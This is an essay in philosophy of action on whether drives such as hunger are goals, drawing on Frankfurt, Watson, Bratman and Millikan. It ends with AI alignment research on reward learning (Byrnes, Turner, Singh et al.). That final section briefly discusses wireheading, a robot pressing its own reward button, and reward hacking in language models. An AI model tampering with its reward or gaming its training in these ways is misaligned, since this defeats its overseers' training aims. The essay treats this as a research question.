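If Butlin is right, hunger isn't an intrinsic desire, so food can't count as one of a person's basic goals on the grounds that hunger is one. Someone who holds that intrinsic desires are goals could reply that hunger gives rise to a desire for food, and that this desire is the basic goal. Butlin's argument doesn't rule this out, because it only separates drives from desires, and the view that goals come from decisions also has to separate desires from goals. A philosopher could accept his whole theory and still hold that an animal's learned desire for a particular food is already a goal, without any decision.

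Matthen argues that hunger is a desire. He describes a man who is hungry at one o'clock. Normally the man would notice his hunger and eat. If he is absorbed in a difficult paper, he doesn't notice it and doesn't eat. If he is about to attend an oral examination, he notices it and decides to eat later. Matthen infers that hunger differs from a habit or a compulsion because it normally leads to eating only when the person is aware of it, and because other reasons can outweigh it. He concludes that hunger provides a reason to eat and needs no further desire to support it.

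This is a good argument that hunger is a desire, but the examination case also fits the view that goals come from decisions. The man has a reason to eat and takes it into account, but he goes to the examination, and eating now never becomes his goal.

### Combining goals with each other and with knowledge

Goals can also be separated from drives by how they combine. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) identify two properties of goals. The first is that they control rational behaviour. Someone whose goal is to run the Boston marathon makes a training plan, keeps to it and turns up on the day. Abel and Ho contrast goals with habits, which may not be rational, and with desires, which may not affect behaviour.

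The second property is that goals are compositional, meaning they combine systematically with other goals and with knowledge. A runner who also wants to avoid injury can adopt the combined goal of running the marathon without getting hurt. She still goes on practice runs, but lengthens them gradually. If she learns that regular stretching prevents injury, she adds it to her routine.

It matters that the goals combine before the agent works out what to do. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows the best route to a big cheese by way of a small blue one, and the best route by way of a small pink one. If it averaged the two routes, it might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. Combining the goals first would lead it to plan a route that collected all three.

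Whether hunger has these properties depends on what one takes hunger to be. A hungry person who finds the fridge empty goes to the shop, acting rationally on what she has just learned. Defenders of the view can say that her decision to eat organises this behaviour. They can also point to cases where hunger fails to combine with other goals. Suppose a woman has decided to eat nothing until sunset. Her goal is to eat after sunset, so she cooks dinner in the afternoon and leaves it alone. Her hunger is not restricted in the same way, and the food smells as good that afternoon as it would if she were free to eat it.

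The toy agent, however, combines food and novelty without having adopted either as a goal. Suppose that it gains a third plan, visiting a market, which would bring 1 unit of food and 2 units of novelty. At hunger 3, its rule gives this plan a score of

(3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 7

while exploring and eating both still score 6. The agent goes to the market. It has found a plan that serves both ends, as the rat does when it collects all three cheeses, and it has used what it knows about each plan to do so. The hunger level has a different part in this. It multiplies food, but it isn't an outcome that the agent could combine with anything.

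By the test of composition, food is as good a candidate as eating for one of the toy agent's goals. Abel and Ho's discussion of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, also suggests that an agent need not decide on its goals. In the standard formulation, a reward function represents the agent's goal, even though the agent never adopted that goal. They also mention a proposal that hunger and thirst are basic pursuits of a decision-maker. They do not offer their two properties as necessary and sufficient conditions for a goal, and the properties alone do not show that a goal must come from a decision.

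### Animals and infants

A dog that trots to its bowl at dinner time seems to have a goal, but it probably has no partial plans of the kind Bratman describes. Matthen says most non-human animals cannot reason, but he still attributes desires to them. His dog eats when hungry unless something distracts it or its training requires it to wait for a word. If only planners had goals, the dog would have none, which is hard to believe.

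Defenders can answer that an animal can decide without planning. In *On Valence*, Carruthers reports growing support for the idea that pleasure and displeasure are a common currency for intuitive decisions in humans and other animals. Matthen gives a reason to think animals need to make such decisions. An animal that moves around cannot forage, rest and hide from a predator at once, so it has to put one first. A barnacle stays in one place and takes what the water brings, so it never has to choose between eating and sleeping. If putting one thing first counts as deciding, then food is the dog's goal while it heads for the bowl and stops being its goal if a loud noise sends it under the table.

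A newborn baby that cries with hunger is a harder case, because it does not seem to choose crying over anything else. On this view, it wants milk but does not have milk as its goal. In *Explaining our Actions*, Carruthers describes actions that come directly from emotions and desires without any decision. Some merely express a feeling, while others look like means to an end and are mistaken for goal-directed actions. Crying could be one of the latter, since it brings milk. Denying that the newborn has a goal is less strange than denying that the dog has one.

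But this reply to the objection makes the view less distinctive. If every selection among options is a decision, the dog decides, but so does any machine that compares two numbers and acts on the larger. Deciding on an outcome then differs little from being moved by the strongest desire. Bratman's richer notion keeps the two distinct but leaves most animals without goals. Defenders need something in between, and Carruthers's account is a reasonable candidate because it requires the animal to assess the options and form an intention, but not to have long-term plans.

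### Acting against a decision

The view gives plausible answers about a hunger striker who eats a bread roll, whether she does it on impulse or plans it. If she reached for the roll before thinking about it, Carruthers can say that the urge caused the action directly. In that case, her goal was still to fast, and she failed to keep to it. If she hid the roll and waited until everyone had left to eat it, she had worked out how to eat it undisturbed, so on Bratman's account she intended to eat. Eating had then become her goal, even if she still believed in the strike.

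Many lapses are less clear. She might look at the roll for an hour and then eat it, knowing what she is doing but without having planned it. Most people would say she ate it on purpose, because she was hungry. Defenders of the view must say either that she made a decision at the last moment or that she acted on purpose without having a goal. She may have made a decision, but if the only evidence of it is that she ate the roll, the decision doesn't help explain why she ate it.

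Carruthers's account of willpower gives the view more support here, because it describes how an intention can compete with a desire. He considers a student who has decided to study for a test but also wants to play a favourite video game. Her intention directs her attention and memory towards studying, so she starts to wonder where she left the textbook, and it suppresses thoughts and movements connected with the game. This ability grows as the prefrontal cortex matures. Toddlers have little of it, and stress weakens it in adults. So a toddler who decides to wait for a sweet and then grabs it may have had the goal of waiting but lacked the self-control to carry it out.

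On this account, desires and intentions affect behaviour differently. Carruthers argues that intentions have no strength of their own, though the ability to carry them out does. But he also says that desires support intentions. Remembering an intention can make a person want to carry it out, if she values being strong-willed, and she tends to feel bad about anything that gets in its way. The hunger striker's conflict is therefore partly between two affective desires, to eat and to stay firm.

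### Whether decisions depend on prior wants

The most obvious objection to the view is that someone who wanted nothing could not decide on anything. The regress argument for intrinsic desires starts from the same point, and the writers who distinguish intentions from desires largely accept it. Carruthers holds that pleasure and displeasure are the common currency of all decision-making. Bratman assumes that practical rationality ultimately consists in satisfying rational desires. He says intentions shape what it is rational to decide only because planning helps people satisfy such desires overall.

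It does not follow that the wants behind a decision are goals. The woman going to the café could not sensibly have decided to have lunch there without believing that it was open, and nobody would call that belief a goal. But a want does more than inform a decision, because it also provides a standard by which the decision can turn out badly. If she gets her lunch and is still as hungry as before, something has gone wrong, even though she has done what she decided to do.

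Defenders of this view can accept that hunger provides such a standard and that it explains why she chose to have lunch. They disagree with Humeans about whether hunger makes food a goal before she decides to pursue it. The difference has little practical effect in everyday cases, because a hungry person usually decides to eat, but it matters for the hunger striker. We can predict from her decision to fast that she will refuse invitations and ask visitors not to bring food. Her hunger helps us predict what will tempt her and what she may do if her resolve fails. The decision is the better candidate for a goal if goals are supposed to explain how a person organises her conduct over days and weeks, but hunger is the better candidate if they are supposed to be the ends that persist while her decisions change.

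### The toy agent's adopted goals

On this view, the toy agent's goal is to explore at hunger 1 and to eat at hunger 6. Food, novelty and the level of hunger influence which plan it adopts, but they aren't goals, and neither is a high score. Abel and Ho argue that reward numbers have meaning only through the preferences they express, which also counts against treating the score as a goal. If the rule doubled every score, the agent would make the same choices.

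The agent's behaviour at hunger 3 gives the view some support. With only the original two plans available, exploring and eating both score 6, so the scoring rule favours neither. If the planner adopts eating, perhaps by picking at random, then eating is the agent's goal, and nobody could have predicted that from the rule.

However, the planner is not much of a decision-maker, because it forms no lasting intentions and so, by Bratman's standard, does not really settle on anything. Suppose it sets out for food at hunger 3.1, when eating scores 6.2 and exploring scores 6. If its hunger drops to 2.9 on the way, eating scores only 5.8, and it turns back to explore. An engineer could change this by making the planner keep its chosen plan until it has carried it out, look for the means to do so, and ignore any option that would get in the way. The planner would then keep walking towards the food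 at hunger 2.9. Its goal would be to eat, even though its built-in wants, taken together, favoured exploring.

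## The view that a drive counts only if it belongs to the whole agent

A third view holds that an agent's want is her own goal only if it stands in the right relation to her as a whole. Otherwise it is at most a goal of the part of her that produces it. Deciding on an outcome is one way for an agent to make it her own, but there may be others. A woman who enjoys her food may think of her appetite as part of herself without ever having decided anything about it. An addict may instead experience his craving as an attack on him, and on this view such a craving would not count as his own goal.

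The kidneys keep a person's blood at about 90% water, but nearly everyone agrees that this is not one of her own goals. Defenders of the view think the same is true of some of the wants she feels. They disagree about how a want must be related to the whole agent to count as her goal.

### Persons and their parts

In 1969, Daniel Dennett proposed one answer, distinguishing the explanation of people and their activities from "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system" (Hornsby 2000, *Personal and Sub-personal*). Personal-level explanations give someone's reasons, while subpersonal ones describe how her parts work. For example, saying that a hunger striker pushed away a plate of bread to protest against her imprisonment gives her reason. Saying what her AgRP neurons and prefrontal cortex were doing describes mechanisms, which have no reasons and are not protesting against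 anything.

This suggests a good argument for assigning goals to whole agents. Someone who has a goal can be criticized as irrational for neglecting the means to it, like the man who wants a Picasso but has no desire to buy the one in front of him. A kidney that no longer regulates the water in the blood is diseased, but it isn't irrational. If having a goal means being open to this criticism, then only something that can have reasons can have a goal, and in a human being that is the person.

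The argument less clearly excludes hunger. In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Rupert rejects Dennett's distinction but lists twelve properties that philosophers have used to mark the personal level. For example, personal-level states are supposed to be conscious, belong to the whole organism, feature in everyday explanations of behaviour and make actions intelligible. Hunger has all four properties, while the firing of AgRP neurons has none. Dennett's distinction therefore treats hunger as a state of the person, separate from the mechanism behind it. Anyone who thinks that a person's hunger can fail to give her a goal needs a further distinction among her own desires.

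Hornsby defends Dennett's original distinction but says that Dennett later abandoned it. He became better known for the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as rational.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes a person's first-order desires from her second-order volitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat. A person's will, in Frankfurt's sense, is the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be her will.

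Wanting to have a desire is not enough for a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug to understand them better. Because the doctor doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug, he has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts whose addictions have the same physical cause and are equally irresistible.

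Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug, he also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition in favour of refraining. Frankfurt grants that both first-order desires are literally his. But by siding with the desire to refrain, the addict makes it "more truly his own" and withdraws from the desire for the drug. He can therefore meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug is not his.

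The wanton addict has no second-order volitions, so he does not care which of his desires he acts on. He may be clever and may deliberate at length about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants the craving to move him.

Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew his craving if it faded. His will is not free in Frankfurt's sense, because he would take the drug whether or not he endorsed the craving. Yet Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, since he has made the desire his own.

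Frankfurt writes about freedom and responsibility and does not discuss whether the drug is one of the addict's goals. A natural extension of his view is that getting the drug is a goal of the willing addict but not of the unwilling one, whose goal is to stay off it. The willing addict's craving is his own, but not because he produced it, and he could not get rid of it if he tried. So a want can belong to the whole agent even if it is built in and irresistible, and hunger could belong to the agent in the same way.

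However, the extension has trouble with an unwilling addict who spends a day borrowing money and finding a dealer. He is working out the means and avoiding whatever would get in the way, which on Bratman's account shows that he intends to get the drug. It would be odd to say that he doesn't have the goal of getting it, and assigning the goal to his craving doesn't help, because the addict himself does the planning and acting. More plausibly, he has the goal, but it is less fully his own than the goal of refraining, which is close to what Frankfurt says about the two desires. A defender who accepts this has made ownership a matter of degree and can no longer say that a desire the agent rejects is never his goal.

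### Watson on hunger and value

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, separates what a person values from what merely moves her. Her valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what is best to do. Her motivational system consists of the considerations that move her to act. The two overlap a great deal, since we would doubt that someone held a value if it never inclined her to do anything. But hunger, lust, anger and fear also produce desires, which arise and persist regardless of what she judges to be good.

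Watson's examples include a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with a racquet. The player wants this even though he sees no value in injuring his opponent, not even a small benefit that other considerations outweigh.

Watson distinguishes desires that reflect a person's values from those that don't by their source and their place among her other ends, rather than by their object. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant, and all three may be true at once. Learned desires and aversions can also be independent of a person's values, and Watson's test then treats them the same way as drives. For example, a woman whose upbringing taught her that divorce is always wrong may recoil from it long after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married.

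The test also admits many drives. People value eating partly because food appeals to them when they are hungry. Watson imagines a life in which we never felt hungry and got our nourishment from tasteless capsules. He expects the thought to make us uncomfortable, and he takes this to show that we value having the appetite as well as satisfying it. On his account, most people's hunger usually fits with their values.

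Watson's distinction allows a more precise verdict on people who refuse food. He contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One thinks that sex is good but that celibacy is better for him, so he regards giving up sex as a loss. The other thinks that his sexual desires are the work of the devil, so he sees no loss in abstaining. A hunger striker is usually like the first man. She regards the meals she gives up as good, so food is still among the ends she values, although the protest ranks higher. An ascetic who regards her hunger as a corruption of the soul is like the second man, and food is not among her ends.

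These two women might go without food for the same number of days and feel equally hungry. Food is a goal of both if intrinsic desires are basic goals, and of neither while they fast if goals come from decisions. Of the three accounts, only Watson's distinguishes between them, and the difference is real. He points out that any unsatisfied desire gives a person some reason to get rid of it, but she could do that without satisfying it, by taking a tranquilliser or a cold shower. A pill that permanently removed hunger would give the ascetic everything she could want from a meal, but the hunger striker would lose something she hopes to enjoy again after the strike.

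### Whether identification is one more desire

Watson objects that second-order volitions are "simply desires". When a craving conflicts with an aversion, a desire to be moved by the aversion adds another desire to the conflict without explaining why this one is more the person's own than the others. The person could also be a wanton about his second-order volitions and not care which of them prevails. If a third-order desire is needed to resolve this, the same question arises about that desire.

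Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He says that a decisive commitment to a desire "resounds" through all the higher orders. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, he can properly say that there is no further question about whether he wants to want this. Watson replies that this is arbitrary if it only means refusing to go any higher. If the commitment is what ends the regress, the hierarchy of desires is unnecessary, because a person can commit himself to a course of action directly. Watson thinks people generally do this. They ask what is most worth doing, and they want a particular desire to move them because of their answer.

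R. Jay Wallace similarly holds that a desire becomes autonomous when the person affirms its end rather than the desire itself, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Normativity and the Will*. Frankfurt kept the hierarchy in his later papers, but held that the series of higher-order desires stops when a person is satisfied with her higher-order desire, meaning she has no inclination to change it. This avoids the regress, but a person might lack that inclination merely because she is worn out.

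Watson's account faces a similar difficulty. A person may have absorbed her values from her parents, and she can ask why those values should have more authority than her appetites. Watson answers that she can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of her other values, so she could not reject them all and still have a standpoint. This is a good reason to think her values as a whole are her own, but it doesn't show that any particular one is. Metapsychology's review of Watson's collected essays, *Agency and Answerability*, also reports Frankfurt's complaint that Watson makes human agency too evaluative, since people don't always need to assess their desires. In the essay Frankfurt was replying to, Watson separates what a person values from what she cares about, which may include things she can't help caring about.

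Bratman holds that a person identifies with a desire by having a policy about it. Millgram (2013) explains in *Segmented Agency* that such a policy is an open-ended plan. A university department that is hiring, for example, might have a policy of giving great weight to an applicant's field and none to rank. Similarly, a self-governing policy determines which of a person's desires may set ends for her and how much weight they get. Most people have a policy, usually unstated, of treating hunger as a reason to eat, and the hunger striker has suspended hers until the strike is over. Bratman thinks such policies can represent a person's own standpoint because they keep her conduct coherent over the years, and so help to make her the same person throughout.

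Millgram is not convinced, because a person's values rarely settle which policy she should have, and she often adopts one just because she needs some policy. He describes universities whose honour codes require lecturers to treat every student as honest. A lecturer can follow the code in everything he does while being sure that a student has cheated. His policy governs his conduct, but he is only pretending to believe the student is honest.

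Identifying with a drive need not mean having one more desire, because it could consist of a commitment, a value or a policy. Yet a person could feel detached from any one of these, as the lecturer does. The view can still be defended if it claims only that some drives are more the agent's own than others. The hunger striker's fast is more her own than a sudden urge to grab some bread, because her values and plans support the fast but not the urge.

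### Agents without higher-order attitudes

Frankfurt counts all very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons. He allows that animals make choices and that some appear to deliberate. Watson says that animals, as we normally think of them, have appetites and perhaps passions but no valuational system. If a want were an agent's goal only when the agent endorsed it, a dog trotting to its bowl would have no goal. This is as hard to believe as it was when the proposed test was planning.

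Neither philosopher draws that conclusion. Frankfurt says that the wanton addict has no identity apart from his first-order desires, which suggests a more lenient rule, that a desire is an agent's own unless the agent disowns it. Under this rule, an agent that cannot take sides among its desires cannot disown any of them, so they are all its own. The rule could also cover adults, who in Frankfurt's view sometimes act on desires about which they have no second-order volition. A man who takes a biscuit without thinking about his appetite has neither endorsed nor rejected it, and we would naturally say that he was after the biscuit.

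This lenient version is the most plausible form of the view, and it makes food a goal of most hungry people and animals. But it isn't enough by itself, because nobody has rejected the 90% water level that her kidneys maintain in her blood either. It also needs Dennett's distinction, which excludes the work of the kidneys whether or not anyone has rejected it. On the combined version, a drive gives an agent a goal if it is a desire of the whole agent and the agent has not rejected it.

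### Millikan's eye-blink

Ruth Millikan denies that a person's purposes differ deeply from those of her parts. Trakakis's *Varieties of Meaning*, a review of Millikan's 2004 book of the same name, describes the common-sense contrast she rejects. On that view, a conscious intention not to blink is a genuine purpose, while the blink reflex has the purpose of keeping foreign objects out of the eye only in a metaphorical sense. Millikan replies that the two purposes have the same status, because purposes of every kind originate in some form of selection. She adds that the purposes of a whole person consist only of the purposes of her parts and the ways in which those parts were designed to work together.

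Suppose a man is trying to keep his eye open for eye drops, but he blinks. According to common sense, he had one purpose and his eyelid interfered. On Millikan's account, two purposes conflicted, and the reflex's was as real as the intention's.

Millikan, in *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, uses "purpose" to mean etiological function, a past benefit that helps explain why an animal has the mechanisms behind a behaviour. A mouse that flees from a cat across a kitchen floor may also be running towards a broom and towards London. We describe it as running away from the cat because escaping from predators, unlike running towards London, helped its ancestors survive. A blink has the purpose of keeping out sand even if neither the eye nor the animal represents that purpose. The reflex may also fire uselessly many times for each time it protects the eye and still have that purpose (Millikan 1995).

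Learning can give a behaviour a new purpose. If someone blinks more because another person rewards his blinking with smiles, his blinking acquires the purpose of producing smiles. He need not think of this purpose, even unconsciously. A new intention can likewise derive a purpose from the mechanisms that produced it. Millikan compares this to the skin of a chameleon, whose pigment mechanisms have the purpose of making it look brown on a brown surface and green on a green one.

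Millikan distinguishes intentions from reflexes. An animal with intentions achieves its biological purposes by representing its surroundings or its goals internally. Humans also represent facts separately from what to do about them, and combine the two by reasoning. She denies only that this difference makes an intention a purpose in some stricter sense. *Varieties of Meaning* also discusses our taste for sweet foods, and the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning* observe that a person can learn the evolutionary explanation for this taste without her motivation changing.

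Even if Millikan is right about what a person's purposes consist of, a part's purpose need not be the person's. A committee's decision consists only of its members' votes and the rules for counting them, yet an outvoted member's vote is not the committee's decision. Endorsing and rejecting desires could be among the ways a person's parts work together, so her claim about composition is compatible with Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts. Those accounts conflict instead with her further claim that there is no interesting line to draw between a person's purposes and those of the person's parts.

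Subrena Smith (2020), in *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, disputes that claim using biology's distinction between proximate explanations, which describe how an organism works now, and ultimate explanations, which describe why its traits evolved. Smith accepts that intentions and the neural mechanisms behind them plausibly both have biological functions. But she argues that intentions are proximately purposeful while the mechanisms are ultimately purposeful, so an intention's purpose doesn't reduce to the mechanism's, even if intentions can derive functions as Millikan describes. In the eye drops case, the man's intention directs his current action towards an end he has in mind, whereas the reflex has a purpose only because of what blinking did for his ancestors.

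Smith's distinction convincingly separates intentions from reflexes, but it doesn't show that hunger belongs with the reflexes. Hunger has an ultimate purpose, and the desire that comes with it also directs a person towards food here and now. The distinction therefore supports Dennett's line between persons and their parts, but it does little to support the claim that a hungry person doesn't have food as her goal.

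### Whether there is a personal level

Rupert disagrees with Dennett and argues that cognitive science has no use for a separate personal level. He thinks the job of the science is to model data about behaviour, such as how people perform on particular tasks. The best models often combine states that philosophers call personal, such as conscious memories, with states that they call subpersonal, and the models don't depend on sorting these states into two levels. Carruthers's account of willpower is mixed in this way, because it explains how well a student resists a video game in terms of her intention, her desire and the maturity of her prefrontal cortex.

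Some philosophers reply that science has to explain capacities that persons obviously have, such as perceiving things. Rupert finds no evidence that scientists succeed by favoring a model because it fits such a capacity better, even though it fits the data worse. Psychologists count the people in their experiments, but this only records which body produced which results, and the cause of those results might lie in one part of that body.

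Rupert does not deny that people have desires or that desires differ from each other. He points out that solids and gases have different causal properties without belonging to separate levels of nature. Frankfurt's and Watson's distinctions could therefore survive as differences between states in a single system, where the person's values and policies support some desires but not others. The combined version of the view would need some other way to exclude the kidneys. It might appeal to how widely a state influences the rest of the person, but that is a matter of degree. Hunger affects her attention, mood and plans, whereas the regulation of her blood normally affects few of these.

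His argument also concerns only how to explain behaviour. Frankfurt wanted to know when people are responsible for what they do, and concluded that the willing addict may be morally responsible for taking the drug. A distinction could matter for judging responsibility even if cognitive scientists didn't need it for any of their models.

### A toy agent that takes sides

The toy agent as first described is a wanton, since it has no attitude toward its own scoring rule. On the lenient version of the view, food and novelty are its goals because the rule steers the whole agent and nothing in the agent rejects them. On the stricter version, which requires endorsement, the agent has no goals of its own, and food and novelty are at most goals of the scoring part.

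Suppose that an engineer adds a third subsystem, an overseer, which can raise or lower the score of any plan that includes food. At hunger 6, four settings of the overseer correspond roughly to the human cases:

| Overseer's adjustment | Score for eating | Score for exploring | Plan adopted | Human case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | Eating | Wanton addict |
| +4 | 16 | 6 | Eating | Willing addict |
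| −4 | 8 | 6 | Eating | Unwilling addict |
| −8 | 4 | 6 | Exploring | Hunger striker |

The agent eats under the first three settings. If the overseer represents the agent, food is fully the agent's own goal at an adjustment of +4 but not at −4.

Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies here too. The engineer could remove the overseer and write its adjustment into the scoring rule, so that every plan with food in it lost 4 points. The agent would make the same choices as before, and the penalty would look like one more want. For the overseer's stance to count as the agent's own, the overseer would have to do more than adjust a score. Bratman's policies suggest that it might plan the agent's route days ahead to avoid places with food, and increase the penalty whenever rising hunger threatened the plan. It would then be organising the agent's conduct over time, which would give some reason to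 treat the pull towards food as the want of only a part of the agent.

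## The view that drives and reward signals shape goals without being goals

On a fourth view, drives shape an agent's goals but are not goals themselves. Suppose a woman once ate the soup at a certain café when she was hungry, enjoyed it, and has wanted it ever since. Her hunger helps explain why she wants the soup, much as a strict teacher may explain why a former pupil loves playing Bach. The pupil's goal is to play Bach, not to earn the teacher's praise, even if praise first kept him at the piano.

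AI alignment researchers have developed this view furthest, because anyone who trains a system with a reward function needs to know what the system will pursue afterwards. Several use human hunger as an analogy.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain into a steering subsystem and a learning subsystem. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes fix most of its wiring, and it supplies innate drives such as hunger and aversion to pain. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala. Its outputs are useless at first, but over a lifetime it learns a model of the world and finds plans that work.

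The steering subsystem has no concept of soup, cafés or money. People learn about these things during their lives, and genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent them. But the steering subsystem gets its own signals about taste, pain and the body's energy supply. When an underfed person eats, the steering subsystem sends a reward signal, and the learning subsystem forms a desire for whatever seemed to bring that reward. This desire is for something in the person's model of the world, such as lunch at a particular restaurant. Planning then turns the desire into actions, such as walking to the bus stop.

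Byrnes applies this account to noble desires as well as bodily ones. He thinks a hunger striker's desires for food and for freedom both come ultimately from innate drives, including social drives in the case of freedom. He therefore rejects the idea that the learning subsystem holds a person's real desires and the steering subsystem her mere urges. His view differs from Frankfurt's and Watson's because it gives both desires the same kind of origin. Byrnes presents this as his current belief, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

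### The agent and the demon

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (Byrnes, 2021) describes how reward could produce desires without being what the agent desires. Byrnes imagines an agent that plans according to its desires, together with a "demon" that edits them. The demon stands for a simple learning algorithm. The process has six steps:

1. The agent starts with no desires at all.
2. Once it has acquired some, it considers a plan, and its present desires give the plan 10 points.
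3. It carries out the plan, and the reward function gives the result −5 points.
4. The demon detects the gap of 15 points between the two.
5. The demon doesn't understand the world or know what determines the reward, so it follows a rule of thumb. For example, it may lower the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.
6. The agent makes its next choice with the edited desires.

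In reinforcement learning terms, the desires are learned predictions of reward, and the demon is the procedure that corrects them. The agent can find out how the reward function would score a plan only by trying it, just as someone who expects a film to be dull the second time has to watch it again to discover that they enjoy it more. In this simplest version of the model, only the agent's desires affect its choice, and the reward has an effect only after the agent has acted.

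The model also explains why the agent need not want reward. A child learns that eating sweets is rewarding. Once she can predict the reward accurately, no prediction error remains, and the demon stops editing. Years later she may learn that certain signals in her brain accompany the sweets, but this doesn't make her want the signals, because the desire for sweets already accounts for the reward. Timing may also matter, because if the demon gives credit to whatever came slightly before the reward, the reward signal itself arrives too late to get much of it. Byrnes accepts that some credit may still go to the signal, and suggests that almost everyone has a weak desire for it alongside other desires.

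An agent that knows about the demon may oppose it. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his hypothalamus and brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children. If his only goal were reward, he would have no reason to object to an edit that made his desires better at predicting reward. This is a good argument for distinguishing learned goals from the process that trains them, because a person can have goals that the process threatens.

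Byrnes writes of "desires", and includes a smoker's inability to resist another cigarette, because he thinks "goal" suggests something more coherent and more concerned with the future. His model of where desires come from therefore does not show that every learned desire is a goal, and someone who accepts it could still hold that only decisions turn desires into goals.

### Having goals and serving them

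In an online exchange, Steven Byrnes distinguished between having explicit goals for the future and having been designed to accomplish goals. He thinks the steering subsystem fits only the second description, as a sandwich does. Evolution built the steering subsystem to keep people alive and fed, and a sandwich is designed to be tasty and nutritious, but in his view neither has goals of its own. Byrnes himself fits both descriptions, since he wants his children to have good lives and natural selection designed him to pass on his genes, whether or not he wants to.

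This applies the distinction between goals and functions to a part of the brain. Hunger's usefulness for survival does not give the steering subsystem the goal of survival. But the hypothalamus is a harder case than the sandwich, because it detects a shortage of energy and responds in ways that tend to correct it, whereas a sandwich does nothing to affect whether anyone eats it. The hypothalamus therefore has some persistence and plasticity, the two marks of goal-directedness that Nagel looked for. Byrnes can reply that it has no explicit goal, since it doesn't represent any future outcome. That reply works only if goals have to be explicit, which someone who counts a homing torpedo as goal-directed would deny.

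### Turner on reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward changes the system that receives it by making the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward more likely to recur. In Turner's account, people misread a reward function when they treat it as a statement of how good different outcomes are.

He describes someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in her brain, which strengthens several earlier thoughts, including that seeing her friends would be fun, that the pizza shop was nearby, and that she should lift the slice to her mouth. None of these thoughts is about reward. If she had gone there thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought and made her a little more like someone who cares about reward for its own sake. So reward can become a goal, but only if the person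 is already thinking about it when it arrives.

Turner makes the same point about a machine. Suppose a human trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. The robot later works out that the button causes its training. It could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin. Pressing the button is therefore a bad plan, given what the robot has learned to care about.

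Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce systems that aim at reward. He says that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. He adds that training selects equally strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If a system gets reward only when it reaches a certain place, and the only red object is there, then training equally favours pursuing reward, the place and red objects. This shows that we can't infer a system's goal from its reward function alone. It doesn't show that the goal is something other than reward, and Turner claims only that reward is not the goal by default.

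In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts the essay to methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without giving it a model of the world to plan with, although he thinks the main lessons apply more widely. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with him, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner had argued that a system would not think about reward early in training, when its goals were forming, because it would not yet know what reward was. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he withdraws this argument for language models, which already have the concept of reward from the text they were trained on.

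In a footnote to the original essay, Turner asks whether people would choose pizza without the pleasure of eating it or the pleasure without the pizza. He expects most to choose the pleasure, unless they are very hungry. This is awkward for his view because, by his own definition, an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward is a reward optimiser. He can avoid calling most people reward optimisers because he doubts that pleasure and reward are the same thing, and because one choice about pizza doesn't show what someone cares about in general. But the example suggests that, with pleasant food, people want more than what their rewards have trained them to pursue.

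### The hungry and thirsty agents

Both Byrnes and Turner use evolution as an example of a process that shapes what organisms want without making them want what it selects for. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) had already tested a version of this idea by simulation in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. They looked for the built-in reward that would best serve an agent if its fitness depended only on how often it ate.

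The agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. One corner always had food and another always had water, but the corners differed from one simulated world to the next. Eating stopped the agent's hunger for one time step. Drinking stopped its thirst for longer, with a 0.1 chance of thirst returning at each step. The agent gained one point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. It gained nothing for drinking, but it could not eat while thirsty, so it had to keep going back for water.

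The agent did not know its fitness. It learned from a separate reward function, which gave a number to each combination of hunger and thirst. For every action it could take in every situation, it kept an estimate of the reward to come, and after each step it revised the estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + 0.99 × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Because the formula includes the best estimate for the next situation, value spreads backwards from rewarding situations to the squares that lead to them. The agent can therefore learn to favour the route to the water before it gets there.

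Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, with agents that lived for 75,000 steps. The one that produced the highest average fitness was:

| State of the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The agent spent nearly all its time hungry, so the first two rows matter most. The difference between them is a penalty for thirst of −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04, even though thirst in itself did not reduce fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst, and performance peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some of the other functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agents drank far more and did not eat often enough.

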